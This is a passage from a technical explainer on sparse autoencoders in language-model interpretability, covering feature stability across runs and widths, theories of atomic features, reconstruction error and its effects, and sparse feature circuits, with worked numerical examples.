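If some features appear in nearly every run, researchers can build a dictionary from them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and formed a new SAE from the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probability. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE had almost the same explained variance as an ordinary one. Its score on single-feature probing rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and its automated interpretability score from 0.818 to 0.850. The probing gain is smaller than the noise that Chanin measured in the standard version of that test.

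Selecting for reproducibility may discard some useful directions. During the brief training, some features moved towards directions that were less likely to reappear, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. The method also requires several full training runs, although a modest number was enough to remove most unstable features.

Another method, simple ensembling, puts the features of several SAEs into one large dictionary without removing duplicates. Archetypal SAEs tie each feature to patterns found in the training data, but their developers tested them on vision models, and Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from them on text. Giving more weight in the loss to directions in which activations vary little also reduced instability, but it substantially lowered explained variance.

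### Changing the width

Researchers would like a dictionary that is unique, complete and made of features that can't be divided further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such a set canonical and argue that making an SAE wider does not produce one. When they retrained their L1 SAEs for GPT-2 at the same width, 94% of features had a match in another dictionary of that size. Differences appeared mainly when they compared dictionaries of different sizes.

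Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, inserts features from a wide dictionary into a narrow one and measures the change in reconstruction error. Suppose the activation vector is (3, 2) and the narrow SAE reconstructs it as (3, 0), with a squared error of 4. If an inserted feature adds (0, 2), the error falls to zero because the feature supplies information missing from the narrow SAE. They call this a novel feature. If the inserted feature adds (3, 0), the reconstruction becomes (6, 0) and the error rises to 13, because the narrow SAE already represented that information. They call this a reconstruction feature.

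They applied this to eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used decoder similarity to predict which kind each feature was. In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. Wider dictionaries therefore split existing features and also add features that the narrower ones lack.

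Some reconstruction features resembled several features in the narrower dictionary at once, as a "blue square" feature would resemble both "blue" and "square". To break such features down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 directions, the meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used an average of four to rebuild each direction. The features it used to rebuild the direction for Albert Einstein included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E.

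A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled features in an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced the parts with the closest ordinary features and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Features in a wide dictionary can therefore often be approximated as sums of features in a narrow one.

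This is weaker evidence that the SAE combined separate concepts to save on active features. The model itself might represent Einstein as one unit whose direction overlaps with those for scientists and Germany, in which case a meta-SAE would find the same parts. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the remaining 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

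Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths for each task. They studied only GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B and didn't test dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Changing the amount of training data

An SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its features settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 features on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, and also recorded counterpart agreement, which only requires the encoder and decoder matchings to pick the same partner, however dissimilar. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they found:

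| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction changed far less. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the references, and those trained on 25 or 50 million were very close. Scores on other tests, including automated interpretability, often fluctuated with no clear trend. A researcher who stopped training when these measures levelled off could have a dictionary in which most features would still change with more data.

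A strict match of 100% isn't a realistic target, because even two SAEs trained on the same large dataset differ when their seeds differ. The runs in this experiment may also have started from the same weights, since two of the paper's three example pairs have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. A common start would help explain why so many features had the same partner despite low similarity, and it would mean that the strict figures overstate how well runs with different seeds would match. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all used one seed, so matches between its layers may partly reflect the starting weights.

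Ghosh and colleagues also prove conditions under which an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data should converge to the same features as one trained on all of it. Both runs must have the same objective, the sampled loss must approach the true average loss, training must find the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the features. More data directly helps only with the second condition. If several dictionaries are equally good, two SAEs can be trained on unlimited data and still converge to different ones.

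### When a sparse decomposition is unique

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the strongest argument that a single correct dictionary could exist. They start from a postulate, a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. Every activation vector is exactly

$$\mathbf{x} = A\mathbf{z}$$

where the columns of $A$ are the directions of $M$ atomic features and $\mathbf{z}$ lists their strengths. None of the strengths is negative, and at most $K$ are above zero. The directions must also be distinct enough that two different lists never give the same vector. Formally, there is a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that

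$$\lVert A\mathbf{v} \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert$$

for every $\mathbf{v}$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries, because the difference between two lists can have that many.

This guarantees that someone who knew $A$ could work out $\mathbf{z}$. Finding $A$ as well requires data in which every combination of $K$ atomic features occurs, with strengths that vary enough to fill out the space those features span. Earlier work had shown that $A$ is then the only dictionary of its size and sparsity that fits. Peng and colleagues prove more broadly that no dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than $K$ features at a time, and that any dictionary with fewer than $M$ features must sometimes use at least $2K$.

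These conditions are hard to meet. If "tree" and "sidewalk" always occurred together, one feature for both would work as well as two separate ones. Points on a circle don't meet the conditions either, because opposite directions never occur together. Real concepts can also be mutually exclusive, so a language model's activations can't contain every combination. If the conditions aren't met, the features aren't guaranteed to be unique, although they might still be for some other reason.

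### The recovery principle

Real dictionaries are probably too small to hold every atomic feature, and their reconstruction is only approximate. Peng and colleagues' main result, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atomic feature $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features outside the $m$ most common. If a dictionary of size $m$ has the right sparsity and a loss close enough to the best possible, it approximately recovers every atomic feature for which

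$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant. The proof assumes that any two features sometimes occur apart and that their strengths are well spread out. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the dictionary keeps the common features and adds rarer ones.

The theorem's guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^2$, a dictionary 100 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only about 10 times as many features. In simulations, however, SAEs recovered many more than the guaranteed number.

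The principle would also explain why so many features vary between runs, since it says nothing about the rarer ones. It makes three predictions that researchers can test:

1. Many features in a narrow dictionary should also appear in every wider one.
2. SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.
3. Wide enough dictionaries should contain both general features and their more specific versions.

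Peng and colleagues tested dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in all five wider ones. When they compared the features' activations instead of their directions, the share was 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

To test the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across collections. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation. Usually almost none of its directions matched, and the share never exceeded 15%.

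The third prediction seems to contradict the evidence on splitting, because it implies that a general feature lost in a medium-sized dictionary should return in a larger one. Peng and colleagues found this for inputs beginning with "a" in the Gemini model. The table shows how often the best "a" feature fired on inputs with four different openings:

| Features in the dictionary | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
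|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, the features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each absorbed part of the "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures "molecules" and expect them to break up into atomic features in a large enough dictionary.

However, width may not be the cause. The two narrower dictionaries used 32 active features per input, and the widest used 128. When the researchers also used 128 in narrow dictionaries, the dip disappeared. This supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning about SAEs that are too sparse more than the idea that extra width brings general features back.

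The theory also relies on an assumption about strengths. If a specific feature $c$ fires only when a general feature $g$ does, then for any number $\lambda$,

$$z_g\mathbf{a}_g + z_c\mathbf{a}_c = (z_g+\lambda z_c)\,\mathbf{a}_g + z_c\,(\mathbf{a}_c-\lambda\mathbf{a}_g)$$

With $\lambda = -1$ and equal strengths, the general feature's activation falls to zero, which is absorption. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the specific feature is sometimes much stronger than the general one, so a negative $\lambda$ would require a negative activation. If a model always represents "starts with S" at least as strongly as "short", their argument does not rule out absorption, even in a very large dictionary.

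The tests also provide little direct evidence about the activations that most SAE research studies. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, usually for search or comparison, whereas a chat model has a separate vector for each token at each layer. Peng and colleagues propose testing the theory on the residual stream next. They also suggest that the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries are too sparse, because features for places in San Francisco have similar directions, as molecules with a common part would. This is a guess that would need further training runs on Sonnet to check.

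### Why a recurring feature may still be an artefact

Some artefacts recur because they lower the training loss whatever the random seed. Absorption does this, so a feature for words starting with "S" that doesn't fire on "short" could return in each run with the same gap. The high stability of L1 SAEs therefore doesn't by itself show that their features are more accurate.

A matching direction also doesn't guarantee a matching effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, by removing a feature and then separately removing its match from another seed's SAE. The relative squared difference between what the two features add to the layer is

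$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, $\rho$ is the similarity of their activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two features with a decoder similarity of 0.7 that always fire together at equal strength have a difference of 0.6. Li's limit for a successful match was 0.25, which would require a similarity of at least 0.875 even under these ideal conditions.

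Li applied the same limit to changes in the model's final output. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary width. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, so the other pairs didn't pass by chance. The percentages may differ for language models, but the formula applies to any SAE with decoder directions of length 1.

Even if a feature returns with the same effect every time training is repeated, this shows only that the SAE reliably finds that direction. Removing the direction could disturb later layers even if the model doesn't normally use it to represent the concept. A pattern in the text can also leave a trace in the activations that later layers don't use. To show that the model uses a feature, researchers still need to intervene on it and find the specific effect expected from its meaning.

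## What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary can contain stable, readable features and still miss much of a model's activity. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet each explain at least 65% of the variance in its middle-layer activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The unexplained part could be noise that has no effect on the model's output or information the model uses, and reading more feature labels won't show which it is.

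### Running the model on the reconstruction

The most direct test is splicing. Researchers run the model up to the SAE's layer, replace every token's activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, and then run the remaining layers. They measure how much worse the model's predictions get, usually by the increase in next-token loss. This loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%.

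Suppose splicing raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.2. It's hard to tell whether 0.2 is a lot, so many papers compare it with the damage from replacing the activation vector with zeros. The loss recovered is the share of that damage which the SAE avoids:

$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{zeroed}} - L_{\mathrm{spliced}}}{L_{\mathrm{zeroed}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}}$$

If zeroing the layer gives a loss of 12, the score is (12 − 3.2)/(12 − 3.0), or 98%.

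This score makes the SAE look better than it is because the zeroed model is nearly useless. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers computed. At a loss of 12, the model gives the right token a typical probability of about 1 in 160,000, which is worse than picking at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Even a spliced loss of 3.9, which means the typical probability has fallen from 5% to 2%, would score 90%.

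Gao and colleagues raise this objection and prefer to ask how much training compute a model would need to reach the spliced loss. Loss falls slowly as compute grows. If it falls as compute to the power −0.05, an exponent chosen only for illustration, then in the example

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{spliced}}}{C_{\mathrm{original}}} = \left(\frac{3.0}{3.2}\right)^{1/0.05} \approx 0.27$$

The spliced model is therefore only as good as one trained on roughly a quarter of the compute. This fraction depends heavily on the exponent, and would be about half if the exponent were 0.1.

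For GPT-4, the 16-million-feature dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss, but replacing a single layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This loss is an average over text, so the damage may be uneven and could fall mainly on rare knowledge or particular skills.

The loss can also miss changes in the model's predictions, because it depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose the original model gives that token 50%, a second token 40% and a third 10%. If splicing swaps the last two, the loss stays the same although the model now prefers a different alternative. Many researchers therefore also report the KL divergence, which compares the two sets of probabilities in full:

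$$D = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the original model's probability for token $t$ and $q_t$ is the spliced model's. The divergence would be zero if the swap left these probabilities unchanged, but it is 0.42.

Explained variance predicts the results of splicing only under some conditions. When Gao and colleagues varied the width of their SAEs and kept L0 fixed, the reconstruction error and the damage to GPT-2's predictions followed a clean power law. But TopK SAEs did less damage than other designs with the same reconstruction error, and the relationship could break down when they changed the number of active features after training.

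Comparing different models by explained variance may be even worse. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports that at fixed sparsity, explained variance in the middle layers can rise with model scale while the spliced model preserves the original's behaviour less well. The proposed cause is that activation variance changes with scale. If the variance grows from 10 to 40 and the squared error from 2 to 4, explained variance rises from 80% to 90% although the error has doubled. An informal log is weak evidence for how common this is, but the arithmetic is a good reason not to rank SAEs for different models by explained variance alone.

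### An error that extra width doesn't remove

Wider dictionaries reconstruct better, so the missing part might simply shrink away with enough features. Gao and colleagues tested this by training TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4. They fitted a formula for the unexplained share of the variance, $U$, in a dictionary with $F$ features and $k$ active per token:

$$U = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln F - 0.042\ln k \ln F} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

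The first term falls as the dictionary gets wider. The second doesn't contain $F$ at all, so no amount of extra width reduces it. The formula gives these values:

| Features | Unexplained at k = 32 | Unexplained at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 25% | 20% |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 20% | 18% |

Increasing k, the number of features active at once, reduces reconstruction error more than adding features to the dictionary. At 16 million features, raising k from 32 to 128 reduces error by about 7 percentage points, while making the dictionary 64 times as wide at k = 32 reduces it by about 5. The formula holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial once k approaches the number of dimensions.

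Wider dictionaries also take much more compute to train. The number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as the width to the power 0.65. A dictionary 64 times as wide would therefore need about 15 times as many tokens and, because each token also takes more compute to process, about 950 times the compute. Within the GPT-4 family, larger language models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as width increased.

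Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor, but including one made their formula fit much better. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. An SAE can reduce the error from noise only by covering the noise with features, which gets much harder as the number of dimensions rises. On the circle in the earlier example, four times as many features cut the error about fifteenfold. In a shape with $d$ dimensions, the error falls roughly as $F^{-2/d}$. With 1,000 dimensions, doubling the number of features would reduce the error by only about 0.1%, a decline so slow that it looks like a floor on a graph. Curved shapes with fewer dimensions could also slow the improvement, as Michaud and colleagues proposed.

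The floor is the level this training method seems to approach at practical widths. It can't be a strict limit, because a dictionary of unlimited width could reconstruct everything. Even so, the missing 18% to 20% is hard to explain as ordinary features that a somewhat wider dictionary would find.

### What the error consists of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, treated the error as something to study in its own right. They used 329 published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each one, they looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the original activation vector:

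$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \approx B\mathbf{x}$$

Testing whether a matrix can predict the SAE's error from the activation can help separate missing features from faults of the SAE. Suppose the activation vector is (*a*, *b*) and the SAE has no feature for the second direction. The error is always (0, *b*), and a matrix that keeps the second number and deletes the first predicts it perfectly. Now suppose the SAE has both features, but a threshold deletes any *a* below 1. The error is (*a*, 0) for weak activations and zero for strong ones. No matrix can reproduce this, because a matrix scales a given direction by the same factor at every strength.

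The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, for activation vectors that the team hadn't used to fit it. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original vectors, but this shrinkage can't fully explain the result. If it did, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation vector, whereas the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

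The predictable share falls as dictionaries get wider. In the middle layers, however, the unpredictable part stays almost constant at a given L0. For SAEs with an L0 of about 60 on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the total unexplained variance as $0.186 + 2.708\,F^{-0.317}$ and the unpredictable part as a constant 0.122. These two fits divide the error into three parts, shown here as shares of the total variance in the activations:

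| Features | Removed by more width | Linear, but remains | Nonlinear | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| 1,048,576 | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 18.6% |

Engels and colleagues attribute the first part to features that the dictionary hasn't learned. The second may be a dense component of the model's activity that a few features can't express. They suggest that the third consists mostly of errors that the SAE introduces. If they are right, only about 15% of the million-feature dictionary's error comes from features that a wider dictionary would learn. The division is specific to this layer and sparsity. In some other layers, the nonlinear part seemed to shrink somewhat with width, and it was smaller in SAEs with a higher L0.

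To check this reading, they needed activation vectors with known features, so they treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations. They ran these through the same SAE with some features switched off, and added noise either to the input, to imitate a dense component, or to the output, to imitate the SAE's own errors. Their estimates tracked the two kinds of noise closely, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on sums of random directions, even without added noise, so it depends on artificial data that resembles what an SAE learns. Noise in the input also slightly affected the estimate of the SAE's own errors.

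Another test measures how well a linear probe can predict a vector's squared length. Suppose two perpendicular features have strengths of 3 and 2 whenever they are present. The possible activation vectors are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 2), with squared lengths of 9, 4 and 13. The dot product of each vector with the probe (3, 2) gives the same numbers. A linear probe should therefore predict squared length well if a vector is a sum of sparse, nearly perpendicular features. The probe's predictions were almost perfect for the original activation vectors, which supports the linear representation hypothesis. For the SAEs' whole errors, the probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in squared length. It did notably worse on the nonlinear part of the error than on the linear part, as expected if the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features.

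Training new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts gave a weaker version of the same result. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are small, and both SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained.

Losing the nonlinear part of the error, whatever it consists of, affects the model's later layers. Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction and ran Gemma on the result. Each part improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more benefit from the linear part.

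If the encoder were the main cause of the error, a better one should reduce it. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for the best combination of features, while keeping the decoder directions and the number of active features the same. Total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. This is evidence that the problem isn't simply a failure to pick the right features from the dictionary. The decoder directions could still be wrong, as they are after absorption or hedging, or the permitted number of active features could be too small. The label "introduced by the SAE" is therefore plausible, but it doesn't specify what in the SAE causes the error.

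Some of the error can be traced to earlier parts of the model. The outputs of SAEs on the preceding layer and its components predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but partly because that error is calculated from the reconstruction. Most of the remainder is still unexplained, so researchers who trace computations through features have to include separate error nodes.

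In Gemma 2 9B, the tokens that a 16,384-feature dictionary reconstructed badly tended to be the ones that a million-feature dictionary reconstructed badly too. An auditor therefore can't assume that a wider dictionary will reconstruct a passage well when a narrower one doesn't.

### Whether the errors are unusually harmful

An SAE's reconstruction error can affect a model much more than a random error of the same size. Wes Gurnee tested this in GPT-2 small by replacing an activation vector either with its SAE reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random point, measured by KL divergence, and shrinkage didn't explain the gap. Gurnee called the SAE's errors pathological for this reason.

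The random points may have been too easy a comparison. A random error spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions, while GPT-2's activation vectors vary much more along some directions than others. Much of the random error therefore falls along directions where the activations hardly vary, and changes in those directions may have little effect on later layers. An SAE's errors are more likely to fall along directions that the model uses.

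In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the test with a more realistic baseline. They generated pairs of random vectors with the same averages and correlations as real activations, and moved the original activation along the difference between the two. An earlier baseline had moved the original activation towards another one. This also subtracts part of the original, and that subtraction turned out to be especially damaging.

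With the new baseline, the gap mostly closed. At layer 6, SAEs with different L0 values changed the predictions about as much as the baseline did. The comparison varied considerably at other layers, which Lee and Heimersheim say still needs explaining. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappeared, which overstates the evidence.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes moving one activation vector towards another in small steps until the model's output suddenly changes. The sharpest change came at around step 41 when the target was a real activation or its SAE reconstruction, and at around step 52 when the target was random. Reconstructions therefore behave mostly like real activations, but a small, systematic delay suggests that they have lost some information.

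The revised baseline shows only that SAE errors aren't much worse than other realistic errors of the same size. They can still be harmful. An error that resembles the difference between two real activations can replace one meaning with another, which may be worse for an auditor than random noise.

Training can also make large errors less damaging. End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activation vectors, so their reconstructions can be far from the originals yet change the output very little. Good predictions after splicing are necessary for a dictionary to stand in for the original activations, but they don't guarantee that the model is still doing the same calculation. An SAE trained only on the final output may preserve it by sending the model along a different computational path, so one variant is also trained to match the activations in later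 layers.

### Which concepts have a feature

A sparse autoencoder may be missing many features even though more width would remove only a small share of its error. Rare concepts barely affect the average error, so researchers have to look for particular concepts to find the missing features.

Templeton and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet in three steps:

1. Give the model a short prompt that names the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record the five features that fire most strongly on the last token.
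2. Have Sonnet write a description of each feature from the passages that activate it.
3. Ask a person whether any description specifically picks out the concept as the most important part of the feature.

A description such as "mid-20th century physicists" would fail for Feynman, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would just be enough to pass.

Wider dictionaries covered more concepts, but large gaps remained. Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. In the 34-million-feature dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

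Some of the extra features in the larger dictionaries came from feature splitting. One San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary became two in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the largest. Other features were new, such as a group for earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart among the nearby features of the smallest.

Whether a dictionary has a feature for a concept depends largely on how often the concept appears and how many live features the dictionary has, as the even-chance rule for the Sonnet dictionaries implies. Frequently mentioned chemical elements almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. When Templeton and colleagues divided out the number of live features, the coverage curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

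They speculate that this follows from Zipf's law, the common pattern in which the *n*th most frequent item is about 1/*n* times as frequent as the first. If an SAE learns concepts roughly in order of frequency, the concept represented by its millionth feature would be a tenth as common as the one represented by its hundred-thousandth.

The frequencies are approximate because the researchers searched for each name as a separate word, so the count for the element lead includes the verb. They could not tell whether frequency in Sonnet's training data or in the SAE's mattered more, since the two were very similar. If frequency in the SAE's data matters more, training the SAE on more medical or legal text could produce features for rare concepts in those fields without a much wider dictionary.

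The reconstruction may preserve a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State could together identify New York City. A borough without its own feature might be represented in the same way. The test could also miss a feature that wasn't among the five strongest or that had a poor description. The 60% figure is therefore the share of boroughs a reader could find by looking for a dedicated feature, and the dictionary may represent more of them.

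Templeton and colleagues think Sonnet probably has orders of magnitude more features than they found. They have no estimate of the total and would have no way of knowing if they had found them all. In the abstract of a later edition, they call the set incomplete and say they lack rigorous methods for testing whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah gives a rough argument for how many features are missing. The largest dictionary has features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude has also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, full coverage would need at least a hundred times as many features. Olah calls these rare features the "dark matter" of neural networks, whereas Engels and colleagues use the phrase for the unexplained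 variance. Rare features could make up the great majority of all features and still account for very little of that variance.

His estimate assumes that each place has its own feature. A model could instead identify a coffee shop by combining features for its neighbourhood, its type of business and its name, so knowing millions of facts doesn't require millions of directions at one layer. The argument is better evidence of how much knowledge lacks a dedicated feature than of how many features remain to be found.

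If those features exist, current methods are unlikely to reach most of them. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, training data would have to grow in proportion to the number of features, and compute in proportion to the number of features times the amount of data. Going from the 11.7 million live features in the largest Sonnet dictionary to a billion would then take about 85 times as much data and 7,300 times as much compute, if the share of dead features stayed the same. Templeton and colleagues expect extracting every feature at every layer to take much more compute than training Sonnet. Olah adds that without far more efficient methods, features below some frequency may be impossible to find.

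## How much of a behaviour the features account for

Even if a dictionary contains the right concept, the model may not use that feature to produce a particular behaviour. Take a feature labelled "plural subject" in a model that continues "The teachers" with "are". Researchers could make four different claims about it:

1. The feature correlates with the behaviour. It fires when the model is about to write "are".
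2. The feature can change the behaviour. Switching it on after "The teacher" makes the model write "are".
3. The model needs the feature. Switching it off after "The teachers" makes the model stop writing "are".
4. The feature belongs to the computation. The model normally works out the verb through it.

The first three claims don't establish the fourth. An edit might change the answer by a route that the model never uses on its own, and removing a feature might change the answer only because it disrupts later layers. The fourth claim can also be true when the third is false. If the model tracks plurals with two features and either is enough, switching off one changes nothing, although the model uses both. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a targeted edit with the predicted effect as only moderate evidence for the fourth claim. Stronger evidence would also rule out other routes and control for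 the SAE's reconstruction error.

### Editing a feature without losing the error

The simplest way to switch off a feature is to set its activation to zero, run the decoder, and pass the result to the rest of the model. But the decoder's output doesn't include the reconstruction error, so this edit removes the error as well as the feature.

Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the list of feature activations, $\mathbf{z}'$ the edited list, and $D$ the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions. An error-preserving edit changes the original activation vector by only the difference between the two lists:

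$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + D(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z})$$

Suppose the activation vector is (4, 3) and the SAE has one active feature, which points along the first axis and fires at 4. The reconstruction is (4, 0) and the error is (0, 3). If later layers add the two numbers, the model's output is 7. Switching off the feature and passing on only the reconstruction gives (0, 0) and an output of 0, as if the feature accounted for all 7. The error-preserving edit adds the error back, which gives (0, 3) and an output of 3, so the feature accounts for 4 of the 7.

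A null edit, which splices in the reconstruction without changing any feature, would reveal the other 3. Researchers could subtract that amount here because the output is a plain sum. In a real model the two kinds of damage can interact, so keeping the error in place is safer. The difference could be large for a dictionary like GPT-4's, whose reconstruction alone seriously damages the model's predictions.

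If the error is kept, switching off a feature will understate how much a concept matters when the SAE has captured only part of that concept, because the rest stays in the error. The edited vector may also be one that the model would never produce. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the edit with others of the same size, choosing replacement values that occur naturally, and checking for effects on unrelated behaviours.

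### Sparse feature circuits

A behaviour usually involves many features at several layers. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer, with 64 features per activation dimension. They then treated each feature and each SAE's error as a node in the model's computation.

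To find the nodes that matter, they compared sentences such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in $m$ when the node takes the value $a_{\mathrm{patch}}$ that it has in the second sentence, while the model processes the first:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\mathrm{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\mathrm{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

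Testing every node this way would take too many runs, so they estimated each node's effect from the gradient of $m$. If $m$ rises by 0.3 for each unit of a feature's activation, and the activation goes from 0 to 2, the estimated effect is 0.6. This estimate was too low in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activation values.

The nodes with the largest effects form the circuit $C$. To measure its faithfulness, Marks and colleagues fixed every node outside the circuit at its average value and calculated

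$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is a model with every node at its average. If the metric is 4 for the full model, 0 with every node averaged and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out nodes that work against the behaviour.

Across four kinds of sentence, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on average, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The comparison favours the feature circuits because some of their nodes are SAE errors. An error node is a whole vector containing everything the SAE missed, so it can carry far more information than one neuron, and nobody can interpret it.

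When Marks and colleagues removed all the error nodes, the circuits' maximum faithfulness fell sharply. Most of the drop came from removing the error nodes for the residual stream, rather than those for the MLP and attention outputs. The SAEs' errors made up only 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, so a small share of the variance can account for a large share of a behaviour.

They measured completeness by removing the circuit and keeping everything else. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the remainder should score 0. Removing only a few feature nodes destroyed the model's performance, even with all the SAE errors left in place. The same effect required removing hundreds of neurons. This is good evidence that the model needs those features for the task, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient, since the model may need the errors too.

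The circuits also become less faithful when they are small enough for a person to study. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must match "athlete" and not "managers", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained. These nodes formed an understandable mechanism, in which some features detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verbs, while others detect the end of the clause in between and carry the number across it. The circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so this mechanism does not account for most of the behaviour, even for a grammatical rule in a very small model.

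### Transcoders and the replacement model

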